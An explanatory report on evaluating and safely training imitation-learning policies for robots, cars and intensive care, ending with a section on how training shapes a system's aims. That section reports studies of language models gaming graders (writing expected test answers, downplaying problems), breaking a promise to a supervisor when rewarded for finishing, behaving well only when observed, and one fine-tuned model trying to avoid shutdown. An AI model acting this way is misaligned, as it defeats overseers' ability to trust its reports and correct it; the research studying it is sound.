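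| Task and input | Lowest held-out error | Last checkpoint | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, exact object positions | 7.3% | 74.0% | 84.0% |
| Transport, exact object positions | 4.0% | 59.3% | 71.3% |
| Square, camera images | 35.3% | 64.7% | 82.0% |
| Transport, camera images | 0.0% | 58.7% | 72.0% |

Held-out error was lowest early in training, but success often kept rising long after the error started to get worse. Holding out 30 percent of the data instead of 10 did not help. A developer who ignored the error and used the last checkpoint would have lost only 10 to 17 points compared with the best one. The true gap is slightly smaller, because the highest of 30 or 40 noisy measurements usually overestimates that checkpoint's success rate.

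*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) partly explains this. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations of a low-cost arm dropping a ball into a basket, then tested 82 checkpoints in 930 real trials. Three of the four were diffusion policies or close relatives, whose training loss measures how well the network repairs a recorded action corrupted by noise, averaged over all noise levels. For the two kinds whose checkpoints Cowling tracked throughout training, this loss on held-out data rose two- to fivefold, while the actions they finally produced stayed about as accurate or improved by up to 29 percent. Stopping at the lowest held-out loss would have ended all these runs a tenth of the way through. The error of the final actions is a much better guide to when to stop.

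Prediction error was a poor guide to which kind of policy to use. With 200 demonstrations, policies with lower error tended to succeed less often. The rank correlation across the five versions tested was −0.90, on a scale from 1 (lower error always goes with higher success) to −1 (the order is exactly reversed). The version with the lowest error, a diffusion policy, succeeded in 3 of 110 trials across all dataset sizes. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Cowling scored some policies over 24 actions and others over 100, and errors grow with distance into the future. But two pretrained policies, both scored over 50 actions, had almost the same error and succeeded in 38 and 73 percent of trials.

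Those two policies differed mainly in how often the arm moved. Once it had started, they succeeded 71 and 73 percent of the time. The diffusion policy with the lowest error left the arm at rest in 96 percent of its trials. Its training recordings began with a short wait before the operator moved, so it had learned to keep a resting arm at rest. This prediction is correct during the wait in held-out demonstrations, which never show an arm that fails to start. Cutting the wait from the training data raised success from 2 in 40 trials to 34 in 70, although held-out error looked slightly worse. Dim lighting on the test bench also contributed to the failures, and testing on demonstrations recorded in brighter light could not have revealed this.

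Cowling proposes checking for this failure offline by showing the policy the opening images of held-out runs and seeing whether its predicted actions would move the arm within a second. The check has not yet been tested.

Within each kind of policy, lower error went with higher success, but the number of demonstrations predicted success just as well. *WorldToken* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 50 policies in a simulated kitchen. Every increase in data reduced the error and raised success, yet in one comparison of similar checkpoints the error fell from 0.138 to 0.132 while success fell from 50.7 to 48.3 percent. Held-out error is useful for confirming that more data is helping, but unreliable for choosing between two similar policies.

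### Causal confusion

A policy can also predict well by using a cue that the demonstrator's action caused. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on, instead of when a pedestrian steps into the road.

Suppose the commuter brakes 40 times per drive for three seconds each time, and the light appears in the next image after the brake goes on. A policy that brakes exactly when the light is on gets the first decision of each braking wrong, and also the first decision after it. It therefore makes 80 errors in 12,000 decisions and is right 99.3 percent of the time. When the policy drives alone, nobody else presses the brake, so the light never comes on and the policy never brakes.

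De Haan and colleagues produced the effect by adding the previous action to the policy's input in two control tasks and three Atari games. In the games, the previous action appeared as a small symbol on the screen. Policies with and without this information predicted held-out actions almost perfectly, but those with it needed many more demonstrations to play well or never did. In Pong, the policy with the symbol had a lower held-out loss but also a lower score. In an earlier driving experiment they cite, which used a realistic video game, adding the car's recent path to the input improved prediction but increased collisions from 3.4 to 6.5.

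Their remedy is to train one network with random parts of the input hidden, so that it learns a policy for every combination of visible parts. They then find the right combination by asking the demonstrator about situations where these policies disagree, or by running the policies and comparing scores. Neither is possible with a fixed dataset. If the light and the braking always occur together in the recordings, more recordings of the same kind won't separate them.

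The problem has since appeared in several forms. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes driving policies that take the car's speed as input and learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and policies with a memory that learn to repeat their last action. Some researchers attribute such failures to covariate shift rather than confusion about causes. Whichever explanation is right, each case has so far needed its own fix unless the demonstrator could be consulted, which is laborious.

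A developer who suspects that a policy relies on a particular cue can test for this on recordings. The developer can cover the light in the images and see whether the predictions change, or score only the moments when the commuter starts or stops braking, where the policy in the example is wrong every time. A sound policy will also miss some of these moments, because people don't brake at exactly the same point each day, so it helps to compare the score with that of a policy trained with the light covered.

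### Scoring recorded driving versus letting the policy drive

In autonomous driving, open-loop tests compare a policy's predictions with recorded drives, while in closed-loop tests the policy controls the car. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for methods tested both ways. The closed-loop scores come from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in a simulator.

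The traditional open-loop measure is the distance between the predicted path and the one the human drove. Across seven methods, its rank correlation with the driving score was only 0.36, which could easily be due to chance. The method with the smallest distance had the second-worst driving score. Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which a simple network matched the best open-loop results using only the car's speed and acceleration, with no data about the road.

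A newer open-loop benchmark, NAVSIM, checks whether the predicted path for the next four seconds would cause a collision, leave the road or make too little progress. Its rank correlation with the driving score was 0.90 across eight methods, largely because they included weak methods as well as strong ones. Among the five with the highest NAVSIM scores, the correlation calculated from the published numbers is only 0.6. One very cautious method, SafeDrive, came third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed-loop driving, which penalises slow driving.

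*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives several reasons why open-loop and closed-loop results disagree. Open-loop tests use only the situations the human driver reached, often penalize safe alternatives to the human's choice, and usually leave out how other drivers would react. Closed-loop results also depend on the simulator and on the controller that turns a planned path into steering. *DriveE2E* (2025) combines the two approaches by letting the policy drive among simulated cars that repeat recorded paths. This reveals drift and failed recoveries, but the other cars don't brake or swerve when the policy gets in their way.

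### Ranking candidates from recordings alone

Better ways of scoring policies on recorded data can at least reduce the number of candidates. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) scores only the moments that decide whether a task succeeds, such as closing a gripper around a bottle. A vision-language model finds these moments in the videos, and the method allows for small differences in timing. Across 27 simulated policies, it raised the rank correlation with success from 0.61 to 0.87. When the policies differed only in how much data they had trained on, ordinary error gave a correlation of −0.90 and the new measure gave 0.70.

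The same idea can take the order of mistakes into account. Kim, Nah and Lee (2026), in *RACE*, score a checkpoint on held-out successful runs as follows:

1. Find similar situations in the held-out runs and measure how much the recorded actions differ. This sets a tolerance for each situation.
2. Give each prediction a score of 1 if it is within the tolerance and a lower score if it is outside.
3. Multiply the scores together along the run, and average this running product over all decisions.

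In a run of ten decisions, a single serious deviation scored at 0.2 gives an average of 0.36 if it comes third and 0.84 if it comes ninth. An early deviation lowers the average more because the policy would probably never have reached the recorded situations that follow it.

On eight simulated tasks, RACE had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with success, compared with 0.52 for held-out loss and −0.22 for squared error. It placed the best of 12 checkpoints in its top five in 95 percent of training runs. It also ranked checkpoints better than the alternatives in 1,800 trials on a real arm. These results use settings chosen for each task, though. In a separate comparison, using the same group of settings for every task reduced the average correlation from 0.80 to 0.69. A developer with no rollouts has no success rates to tune against and should expect a correlation closer to 0.69. Kim and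 colleagues also stress that RACE ranks checkpoints but does not estimate their success rates, so the top candidate may still be too poor to use.

In *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity*, Abbas, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested 281 policies in about 1,700 trials with a robot hand that picks up a network cable and plugs it in. Of 67 offline measures, only five reliably tracked success at plugging in, and only among 21 checkpoints of one kind of policy. All five measured how smooth and direct the predicted movement was. None tracked how often the hand picked up the connector, perhaps because grasps fail at first contact, which a replayed recording does not reproduce.

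### Estimating a score from recorded rewards

If the recordings include rewards, off-policy evaluation can estimate how a policy would perform, as well as rank it. Smith, Maystre and colleagues (2023), in *A Strong Baseline for Batch Imitation Learning*, use it to select settings without any new interaction:

1. Divide the recordings into a part for training policies and a part for evaluating them, and divide the second part again to prevent overfitting.
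2. Take at least two policies whose real performance is already known, and adjust the evaluation method until it estimates both correctly and separates them clearly.
3. Apply the adjusted method to the candidates and select the settings with the highest estimated score.

Smith and colleagues chose policies this way for their own training method, and the chosen policies outperformed the weaker source of auxiliary data on all four simulated walking tasks. Step 2 is demanding because someone must already have run two policies. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that imitation learning normally has no rewards, and that the estimate may not converge for every candidate.

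The simplest form of off-policy evaluation reweights the recorded runs:

estimated score = average over recorded runs of [score × Π π(a | s) / β(a | s)]

Here π is the candidate policy, β gives the demonstrator's probabilities, and the product runs over all decisions. Suppose the candidate always takes the same action in a given situation, and the demonstrator takes that action 95 percent of the time. Over 100 decisions, only about 6 in 1,000 recorded runs match the candidate throughout. Each of these gets a weight of about 170 and all the others get zero, so an estimate from 1,000 recordings uses the outcomes of only about six.

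The estimate also depends on several assumptions:

- The demonstrator sometimes took every action that the candidate might take.
- The recordings contain everything that influenced the demonstrator, unlike in the earlier example of the siren.
- The recorded rewards measure what the developer cares about.
- Conditions in use will be the same as during recording.

The first assumption is the hardest to meet in imitation learning, because a skilled demonstrator seldom shows what follows a mistake. Another form of off-policy evaluation avoids the extreme weights by learning the value of each action, as offline reinforcement learning does, but it has to extrapolate for actions missing from the recordings. Off-policy evaluation is therefore most useful when several people with different habits made the recordings, and least useful when one consistent expert did.

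### Testing in a learned model of the world

A developer can also test the policy inside a learned model of the dynamics (a world model), like the one MILO uses for training. The world model can show a car drifting step by step, which a score on recorded situations cannot. But it might wrongly predict that the drifting car returns to its lane, because every recording shows a car in its lane.

A world model that predicts recorded data accurately can still fail over a long run. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) describes models used to plan the landing of a simulated spacecraft. Some failed badly in use although their predictions on recorded data stayed good or improved, and no offline measure gave a reliable warning. Such failures were few, and nearly all occurred in one task. The paper recommends a small number of real runs as the practical solution.

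Real runs can also correct a world model's estimate. Suppose a policy succeeds in 82 percent of 1,000 runs in the model. The developer repeats 50 starting situations both in the model and on the robot, and finds 40 successes in the model and 35 on the robot. The model overestimates the success rate by 10 points, so the corrected estimate is 72 percent. If the model and the robot gave different results in only five of the 50 pairs, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 9 points, compared with 13 for the 50 real runs alone. If they differed in 11 pairs, the corrected estimate would be no more precise than the real runs alone.

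### Running the policy silently beside a person

In silent running, also known as shadow mode, the policy receives live input and a computer records what it would have done, while a person stays in control. On the commute, this would show whether the policy computes each action within 100 milliseconds, whether the camera still works at night and how often the policy's actions differ from the commuter's. Someone can then judge which of the differences would have been dangerous.

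Silent running adds almost no risk and covers conditions that the training data missed. But the person still determines every situation, so it has the same weakness as an open-loop test. Drift never develops, and the policy that brakes when the dashboard light comes on would do well, because the light comes on whenever the commuter brakes. In a hospital, silent running can measure how often a policy agrees with the doctors, but not what would have happened to patients if the policy had been followed when it disagreed.

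### Staged trials

Only a trial in which the policy acts can test the policy and its surroundings together. A developer can start where a mistake would do little harm. The car might first drive at walking pace in an empty parking lot, then at normal speed on a closed track, then on the real route with the commuter ready to take over. The developer should decide in advance what the policy must achieve to move to the next stage.

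Takeovers make results harder to interpret because nobody knows what the policy would have done next. Counting every takeover as a failure is the cautious choice. If the policy can halt itself, those halts need to be counted separately. Cowling recommends reporting how often a robot fails to start separately from how often it succeeds once started, because failing to start and failing after starting have different remedies.

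If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. With p at 1 percent and n at 300, that chance is 4.9 percent. As with the 300 held-out runs discussed earlier, 300 successes in a row show only, at 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. For n runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate at that confidence is about 3/n.

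| To show a failure rate below | Runs with no failures | Runs if one fails | Hours of 20-minute drives with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 10 |
| 1% | 299 | about 470 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,700 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,000 | 10,000 |

A policy that drives to work and back every day and fails on 1 percent of trips would fail about once every 50 days. That failure rate might be acceptable for a robot that sometimes drops a crate, but not for a car if failure means a crash.

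Many robot studies use ten runs per policy, which is enough to detect only large differences. Abbas and colleagues calculate that ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 69 percent. A study needs about 200 runs of each policy to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 80 and 90 percent.

The developer also needs to run new trials of the policy that scored best, because the scores used to choose it are likely to overstate its success rate. If 20 policies all have a true success rate of 70 percent and each gets ten runs, there is a 96 percent chance that at least one will succeed nine or ten times. Another 300 runs of that policy would give a good estimate of its true rate. Stopping the trials as soon as the results look good also inflates the estimate, unless the developer uses a statistical procedure designed for early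 stopping. A retrained policy needs a new set of trials.

The runs must also resemble actual use. If it snows on 2 percent of mornings, 300 randomly chosen drives will include about six in snow. Six successes show only that the failure rate in snow is below 39 percent. A developer who expects snow to be dangerous should test the policy separately in snow.

### When a simulator is used only for testing

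A method that trains on recordings alone may still need a simulator to test the result. Under the audit procedure described earlier, the method still counts as simulator-free if the developer uses the test only to decide whether to use a finished policy, but not if they use the scores to change the settings and retrain.

A policy trained in a simulator can learn to exploit the simulator's errors, such as tires that grip too well. A policy trained only on real recordings has had no opportunity to do this, so a good simulator result is stronger evidence that it will perform well in the real world. This advantage shrinks each time the developer uses simulator scores to choose between policies.

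A developer without a simulator must get the same evidence from real trials, so the cost formula in the previous section should include these trials. Showing a failure rate below 1 percent on the commute takes 100 hours of supervised driving, even if training took only minutes.

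## Avoiding harm while the system learns

Those supervised drives are also the first time a policy trained only on recordings controls the car. Until then, its mistakes happen only inside a computer and can't hurt anyone, however bad the policy is. This is the most direct safety argument for offline learning. It is harder to tell whether fewer people get hurt in total, because someone has to produce the recordings and the policy eventually has to act.

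### The danger of trial and error

A reinforcement learner has to explore by taking actions that don't look best on current evidence, to learn what they do. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) explains why this can be dangerous. Common exploration rules pick actions at random or favor actions the system has never tried. A bad choice in a video game loses some points, but a bad choice by a robot helicopter may crash it. Programmers can add a rule that makes the helicopter climb whenever it gets too low. Such rules are enough only if few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance, which is unlikely for a system that runs a power grid.

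Amodei and colleagues list several remedies, including practicing in simulation, exploring only where the system can recover from any mistake, and asking a person to check risky actions. They also suggest using demonstrations. A learner with examples of near-optimal behavior might not need to explore at all, or it could start from a policy based on those examples and stay close to it while exploring.

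Learning from demonstrations doesn't guarantee this protection. GAIL, for example, also needs millions of steps of practice. A developer who chooses imitation for safety during training should therefore audit the method as described earlier.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that an agent which explores enough to guarantee eventual optimal behavior in any environment will almost surely be destroyed or incapacitated if its environment is dangerous enough. An imitator avoids this result by aiming only to perform about as well as the demonstrator.

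### Learning from intensive-care records

The argument is strongest in medicine, where Chan and van der Schaar call it unethical to use half-trained policies on patients. *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO* (Golivand Darvishvand, Skinner and colleagues, 2026) gives the same reason for learning from records of children on ECMO, a machine that supports patients whose heart or lungs are failing. Clinicians must keep adjusting the treatment as the child's condition changes.

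The researchers had records from a hospital in Dallas for 78 children, covering an average of 215 hours per child. The children's average age was under five. The researchers averaged the readings over each hour and described the child's situation with 48 numbers, mostly readings such as heart rate and blood acidity and their changes since the previous hour.

The records did not list the clinicians' actions, so the researchers inferred them from changes in four quantities. For example, if the oxygen pressure in a child's arteries rose by more than 25 mmHg in an hour, they assumed that a clinician had acted to raise it. But clinicians can directly set only one of the four, the oxygen concentration in the gas supplied. The other three are measurements of the child's blood, which also change when the lungs recover or get worse. Some of the "actions" that the models learned to predict may therefore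 have been changes that no clinician caused.

The researchers judged each model by its agreement with these inferred actions. They trained it on 77 children, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every child. Most hours brought no change, so ordinary accuracy would have been misleading. If nothing changed in 90 percent of hours, a model that always predicted "no change" would be 90 percent accurate. The researchers instead averaged the accuracies for increases, decreases and unchanged hours, which would give that model only 33 percent. TabPFN, a network pretrained on artificial tables of data, agreed best overall with the inferred actions. The researchers leave to future work the question of whether disagreement between the model and the clinicians is linked to a higher risk of brain injury.

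### Agreement with doctors and benefit to patients

Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, points out that the objective in imitation learning has no term for patient outcomes. If doctors don't know how to treat a disease, a policy that copies them won't learn to treat it.

Insulin treatment shows how serious this can be. In 2001, a trial with 1,548 surgical patients found that using insulin to keep blood sugar close to normal, known as tight control, reduced deaths in intensive care. According to *Intensive glucose control in critically ill adults*, many professional organizations then recommended the practice and hospitals adopted it fairly quickly. In 2009, a trial with about 6,000 patients found that it increased deaths. *The Emperor Has No Clothes?* gives the death rates as 27.5 percent with tight control and 24.9 percent without, or 26 more deaths per 1,000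 patients.

A policy trained on records from a hospital that followed the recommendations in 2008 would have copied the harmful treatment and scored well on a test of agreement with the hospital's doctors. It would have done no more harm than the doctors were already doing. After 2009, however, doctors could read the new trial and change their practice, while the policy would have continued until someone retrained or withdrew it. Researchers also found the mistake through an experiment on patients. A randomized trial is a closely supervised form of exploration, and a learner that only imitates can't replace it.

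Cloned policies can reproduce insulin decisions quite accurately. *Insulin4RL* (2026) tested one on patients it had not seen in training. Given one case where clinicians stopped the insulin and one where they did not, the policy assigned the first a higher probability of stopping 94 percent of the time. Its doses differed from the clinicians' by 0.6 units an hour on average. The test was meant to check that the paper's dataset contained enough information to learn from, and the results are good evidence that it did. They don't show whether the clinicians were aiming for the right blood sugar level.

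A policy can learn something harmful even from good medical decisions if the records leave out the reasons for them. Doctors reduce treatment when a dying patient moves to comfort care, so a model may learn to reduce treatment for any patient who is very ill. Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, tested two models for this by altering the patient data and observing how the recommended treatment changed. When they raised lactate, a warning sign in sepsis, one model lowered its dose of the drugs that support blood pressure, contrary to treatment guidelines. Standard measures of fit can't detect this failure because they score a model higher the more closely it copies the recorded decisions. A developer can run this kind of test without new patients, provided that medical guidelines specify the right response.

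Adding outcomes to the records doesn't fully solve the problem. If doctors give a drug mainly to patients with mild strokes, the drug will look more effective than it is. Earlier studies had reported policies that beat physicians by 10 to 32 percent. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) studied offline reinforcement learning on records of 44,894 stroke patients and found that correcting for this kind of bias in the final outcome was enough to eliminate the apparent improvement.

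Trials are therefore still necessary, and their results are often disappointing. *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) found only ten randomized trials, with about 100,000 patients in total. In eight, some part of the care process improved, such as how early staff noticed that a patient was getting worse, but only two reported fewer deaths.

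### Four ways to collect data for a car or robot

Engineers have more freedom with cars and robots than doctors have with patients, because they can use closed tracks, safety drivers and padded floors. The risk depends mainly on who is in control while they collect the data.

| Scheme | Who is in control | Main danger during collection |
|---|---|---|
| Passive recording | The demonstrator | None beyond that of the activity itself |
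| Noise injection | The demonstrator, with small random disturbances | A disturbance that the demonstrator can't correct |
| DAgger-style correction | A partly trained policy, for some or all of the time | The policy's mistakes, and a person who reacts too late |
| Reinforcement learning | An untrained policy at first, then a partly trained one | Random actions and repeated failures |

Passively recording a commute adds no danger, because the commuter would have driven to work anyway. But it produces the fewest examples of recovery from mistakes.

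*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) compared noise injection with DAgger on the simulated Humanoid. During data collection, the noise lowered the demonstrator's score by only 5 percent, while the policies that DAgger ran scored 80 percent below the demonstrator. The two methods still produced policies of similar quality. When four people taught a real robot to reach an object behind clutter, noise injection improved performance over behavior cloning by an average of 62 percent. If the demonstrator can correct small disturbances, noise injection therefore seems to provide much of DAgger's benefit with far less risk.

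DAgger can also make it harder for a person to drive well. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) tested a version that switches control of the car at random between the human and the policy many times during a drive. The probability of giving the human control started at 85 percent and fell to about 44 percent by the fifth round. A driver whose commands take effect only some of the time feels a delay in the steering and may overcorrect. The researchers suspect that this worsened the training data, because DAgger's results became unstable in the later rounds.

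In Kelly and colleagues' alternative, the policy drives until a human judges the situation unsafe. The human then turns the wheel to take over, steers the car back to safety and returns control by pressing a button. Only the recovery goes into the training data. On simulated roads, this led to fewer collisions and road departures than either DAgger or behavior cloning. Kelly and colleagues warn that the method is unsuitable where a person can't recognize and respond to danger quickly. When they used a real car, a second person served as safety driver, and the parked cars it had to avoid were simulated, so hitting one did no damage.

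DAgger-style correction is hard to make safe because the dangerous situations are also what make its data useful. The version in *Vision-based Autonomous Driving for Unstructured Environments Using Imitation Learning* (2022) deliberately collects data from unsafe and near-collision situations, and repeats this until they become rare. Reinforcement learning is riskier still, because a learner that starts without demonstrations has to learn by trial and error that leaving the road is bad.

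### When the recordings themselves are dangerous

Passive recording adds no danger if the recorded activity would have happened anyway, as when firefighters are recorded fighting an accidental fire. Staging a dangerous activity in order to record it, such as starting a fire to produce training data, does add danger. A developer who wants examples of recovering from a skid has to either find existing recordings or put a driver at risk by paying them to skid.

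Auxiliary data can carry a similar hidden risk. Agrawal, Dahlin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Markov Balance Satisfaction Improves Performance in Strictly Batch Offline Imitation Learning* that some offline methods rely on extra data gathered by running suboptimal policies. The theoretical guarantee of Smith and colleagues requires extra data from a policy that can reach every situation and try every action there. On a road, that would include steering into oncoming traffic. If such recordings don't already exist, collecting them brings back the danger that offline training was meant to avoid.

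### Practice in a simulator

A good simulator also prevents harm during training. A driving system can crash in simulation without hurting anyone and learn to recognize the seconds before a collision, which a careful driver's recordings will almost never show. Generating plain text during training is just as harmless, so avoiding harm is little reason to prefer supervised fine-tuning to on-policy distillation. It is a stronger reason when training an agent that can delete real files or send real messages.

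However, a policy trained in a simulator carries the simulator's errors into use, as in the previous section's example of tires that grip too well. *Towards Superhuman Imitation Learning for Sequential Head-and-Neck Cancer Treatment Decisions* (Corna, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a clinical simulator to train policies intended to do better than physicians at limiting relapses and long-term side effects. If a simulator like this underestimated the late damage from a treatment, a policy could learn to prescribe too much of that treatment. Exploiting such errors is a form of reward gaming, which the next section covers.

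*Absolutist AI* (2023) argues that some risk of extremely harmful actions remains after deployment, however well a system has trained in a sandbox. The risk is greater if the system continues to explore. A policy trained on fixed data avoids the added risk from exploration if its developer stops training it before use, but it can still make mistakes in unfamiliar situations.

### When offline learning only postpones the harm

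A policy trained on fixed data first acts in the real world after training, so errors in preparing the data can stay hidden until then. Researchers often group medical readings into equal time intervals, as in the ECMO study. This can create sequences of events that never happened and teach a policy to expect decisions at regular times. *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) found that, in a diabetes simulator, such grouping made offline reinforcement learning policies perform much worse in live use, and that standard offline evaluation could miss the drop. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* warns that falsely good scores could lead to a clinical trial too early. The experiments did not include the ECMO models, which would need a similar check.

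Harm during training happens once, while a policy's failures in use can recur for as long as people use it. If practice causes some harm but makes the policy safer, offline learning causes less harm in total only up to a certain number of runs:

break-even number of runs = harm caused by practice / reduction in harm per run

Suppose that each of 100 supervised practice drives has a 1 in 500 risk of a crash, which gives 0.2 expected crashes. Suppose also that a policy trained only on recordings crashes once in 5,000 drives, and that practice would reduce this to once in 20,000. Practice then prevents 0.00015 crashes per drive, so it takes about 1,300 drives to offset the crashes expected during practice. A commuter who makes 500 drives a year would need more than two and a half years to reach that number, while a fleet of 1,000 cars making two drives a day each would pass it on the first day.

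A developer seldom knows these rates in advance. By the rule in the previous section, showing a crash rate below 1 in 5,000 takes about 15,000 drives without a crash. The safest course is to expand use slowly, so that an unexpectedly high failure rate shows up while few people are exposed. Researchers took this approach with the AI Clinician, a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. According to Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, a listing for a British study, off-duty doctors reviewed the system's output on batches of patient data before researchers ran it at the bedside in four intensive care units.

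Offline learning will probably lower total expected harm if the recordings come from activities that would have happened anyway, the demonstrator's decisions lead to good results, and someone can step in during the policy's first runs. The advantage is greatest when practice would be very dangerous or when the policy will be used only a limited number of times.

Learning from recordings only delays the harm if the developer puts the policy into wide use straight after training, especially where its mistakes cannot be undone and the recordings contain no examples of recovering from mistakes. Demonstrators may also be harmed before training begins if they have to take risks to produce the data. Where a realistic simulator is available, refusing to use it may increase total harm, because the policy's first emergency then happens on a real road.

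Even when practice is worthwhile, training on recordings first makes it safer. Kelly and colleagues trained all their policies on 10,000 recorded decisions before any of them controlled the car, partly because an untrained policy would have spent its time in situations that a competent driver never reaches.

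## How learning from demonstrations affects what a system aims at

A policy can complete training without hurting anyone and still learn to pursue something its developers did not want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a game-playing agent that earned a reward for collecting a coin. The coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. The two aims produced the same behavior as long as the coin stayed there. Here, a system's "aim" means whatever it keeps pursuing when circumstances change, regardless of whether it has feelings or wishes.

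Reward gaming, or reward hacking, means scoring well on the training signal in ways the designers did not want. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* gives examples of current language models writing the expected test answers into their code, training on the test set and playing down problems in their work. A model can do these things out of habit, without considering its grader. A reward-seeking model, by contrast, works out what its grader will reward and acts on that, so it may behave well until the grader rewards something bad or stops watching.

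### No grader to please

In reinforcement learning, a good guess about what the grader rewards can raise a policy's score on every task. Behavior cloning doesn't reward such guesses, because no program scores the policy's output.

Højmark and colleagues measured how much this matters. Watching a model's behavior isn't enough, because a reward-seeking model and a well-meaning one act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. They therefore changed what the models believed about the grader:

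1. They wrote artificial news articles, papers and textbooks in which the grader prefers one way of writing a loop in Python and users prefer another.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each wrote the loop the first way.

The grader gap is the difference between the two rates. It is large and positive if the model follows the grader and negative if it follows the users. Telling the model about the grader in a prompt would have been easier, but a capable model may disbelieve the claim or recognize a test. Using two copies also removes a confound, since a single trained copy might write more loops of one kind just because its documents had mentioned them so often.

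The researchers applied the method to several stages of a reinforcement learning run that trained OpenAI's o3 model for capabilities, with no safety training. Across 14 programming tests, the grader gap tended to be larger in later stages, while the models' preferences between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little.

Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

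| Stage of the run | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each figure is based on about 300 attempts, so chance can't explain the change. The late model was the more honest of the two when honesty appeared to be rewarded, so an ordinary honesty test with a visible grader could have ranked the models in the wrong order.

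However, the result comes from a single model family. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't always make a model more reward-seeking, and the amount and kind of training probably matter.

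*Physics of RL*, an essay with a mathematical toy model, suggests one reason why. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about the reward, such as what the grader checks, and those that rely on a knack for that particular task. Each approach improves with use, and training makes the more successful one more common. With one kind of task, the knack can easily become the more common approach. With a thousand kinds, each knack gets practice only on its own task and close relatives, while reasoning about the reward gets practice on all of them. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still become dominant if the tasks are varied enough, provided that it gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the knacks do.

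Several of the essay's assumptions are unrealistic by its own account, including the assumption that getting better at a task directly never helps the reward-seeking approach. One reader pointed out that variety also favors useful general skills such as arithmetic, which carries over between tasks without being a form of reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops the idea into a formal account of why traits spread during training. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The absence of a grader is therefore likely to matter most for general-purpose systems and least for a policy that drives only one commute.

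But demonstrations can teach reward gaming directly. Højmark and colleagues needed models with known preferences to check their method, so they used supervised fine-tuning to train three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to favor users, one to favor developers and one to favor the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), their own summary of the work, reports that each version showed the largest gap for its intended authority on short Python tasks. Adding a preference for the grader did not require reinforcement learning.

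*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor et al., 2025), an earlier experiment, used more ordinary examples. It fine-tuned language models on just over a thousand cases of reward gaming in small, harmless tasks such as writing poems. The models then gamed new kinds of tasks and preferred graders who knew less. One model, GPT-4.1, also tried to avoid being shut down and gave users dangerous advice, though the examples included neither behavior.

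People also game their graders. Suppose the commuter drives too fast except near speed cameras. A cloned policy will learn to slow down for cameras, and a developer who tests it on a stretch with a camera will see it obey the limit. The policy has copied the commuter's habit of behaving well under observation, and it doesn't need the commuter's reason for doing so.

The risk is greater when the demonstrator is a language model trained by reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues ran two versions of o3 through tests designed to reveal reward-seeking. Explicit reasoning about graders appeared in 30 to 32 percent of the transcripts, and actions meant to satisfy a grader appeared in 39 to 42 percent. A developer using such transcripts as demonstrations could search for the explicit reasoning and delete it. But at least 7 percent of the transcripts must contain the actions without the reasoning,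 and a text search would miss those.

### Staying close to the demonstrator

If the demonstrator would never do something terrible, a policy that closely resembles the demonstrator might seem unlikely to do it either. How much protection this gives depends on the measure of closeness. Theorists often use the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event:

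distance = maximum over events E of |p(E) − q(E)|

Here p(E) is the probability that E happens in a run by the demonstrator, and q(E) is the probability that it happens in a run by the imitator. If the distance is at most 5 percent, then

imitator's chance of disaster ≤ demonstrator's chance of disaster + 5%

Suppose the commuter has a one in a million chance of a fatal crash on each drive. The upper bound on the policy's chance is then 5.0001 percent, about 50,000 times as high. The policy may be far safer than that, since it might differ from the commuter only in harmless ways, such as lane choice, but being close to the commuter's driving isn't enough to guarantee that.

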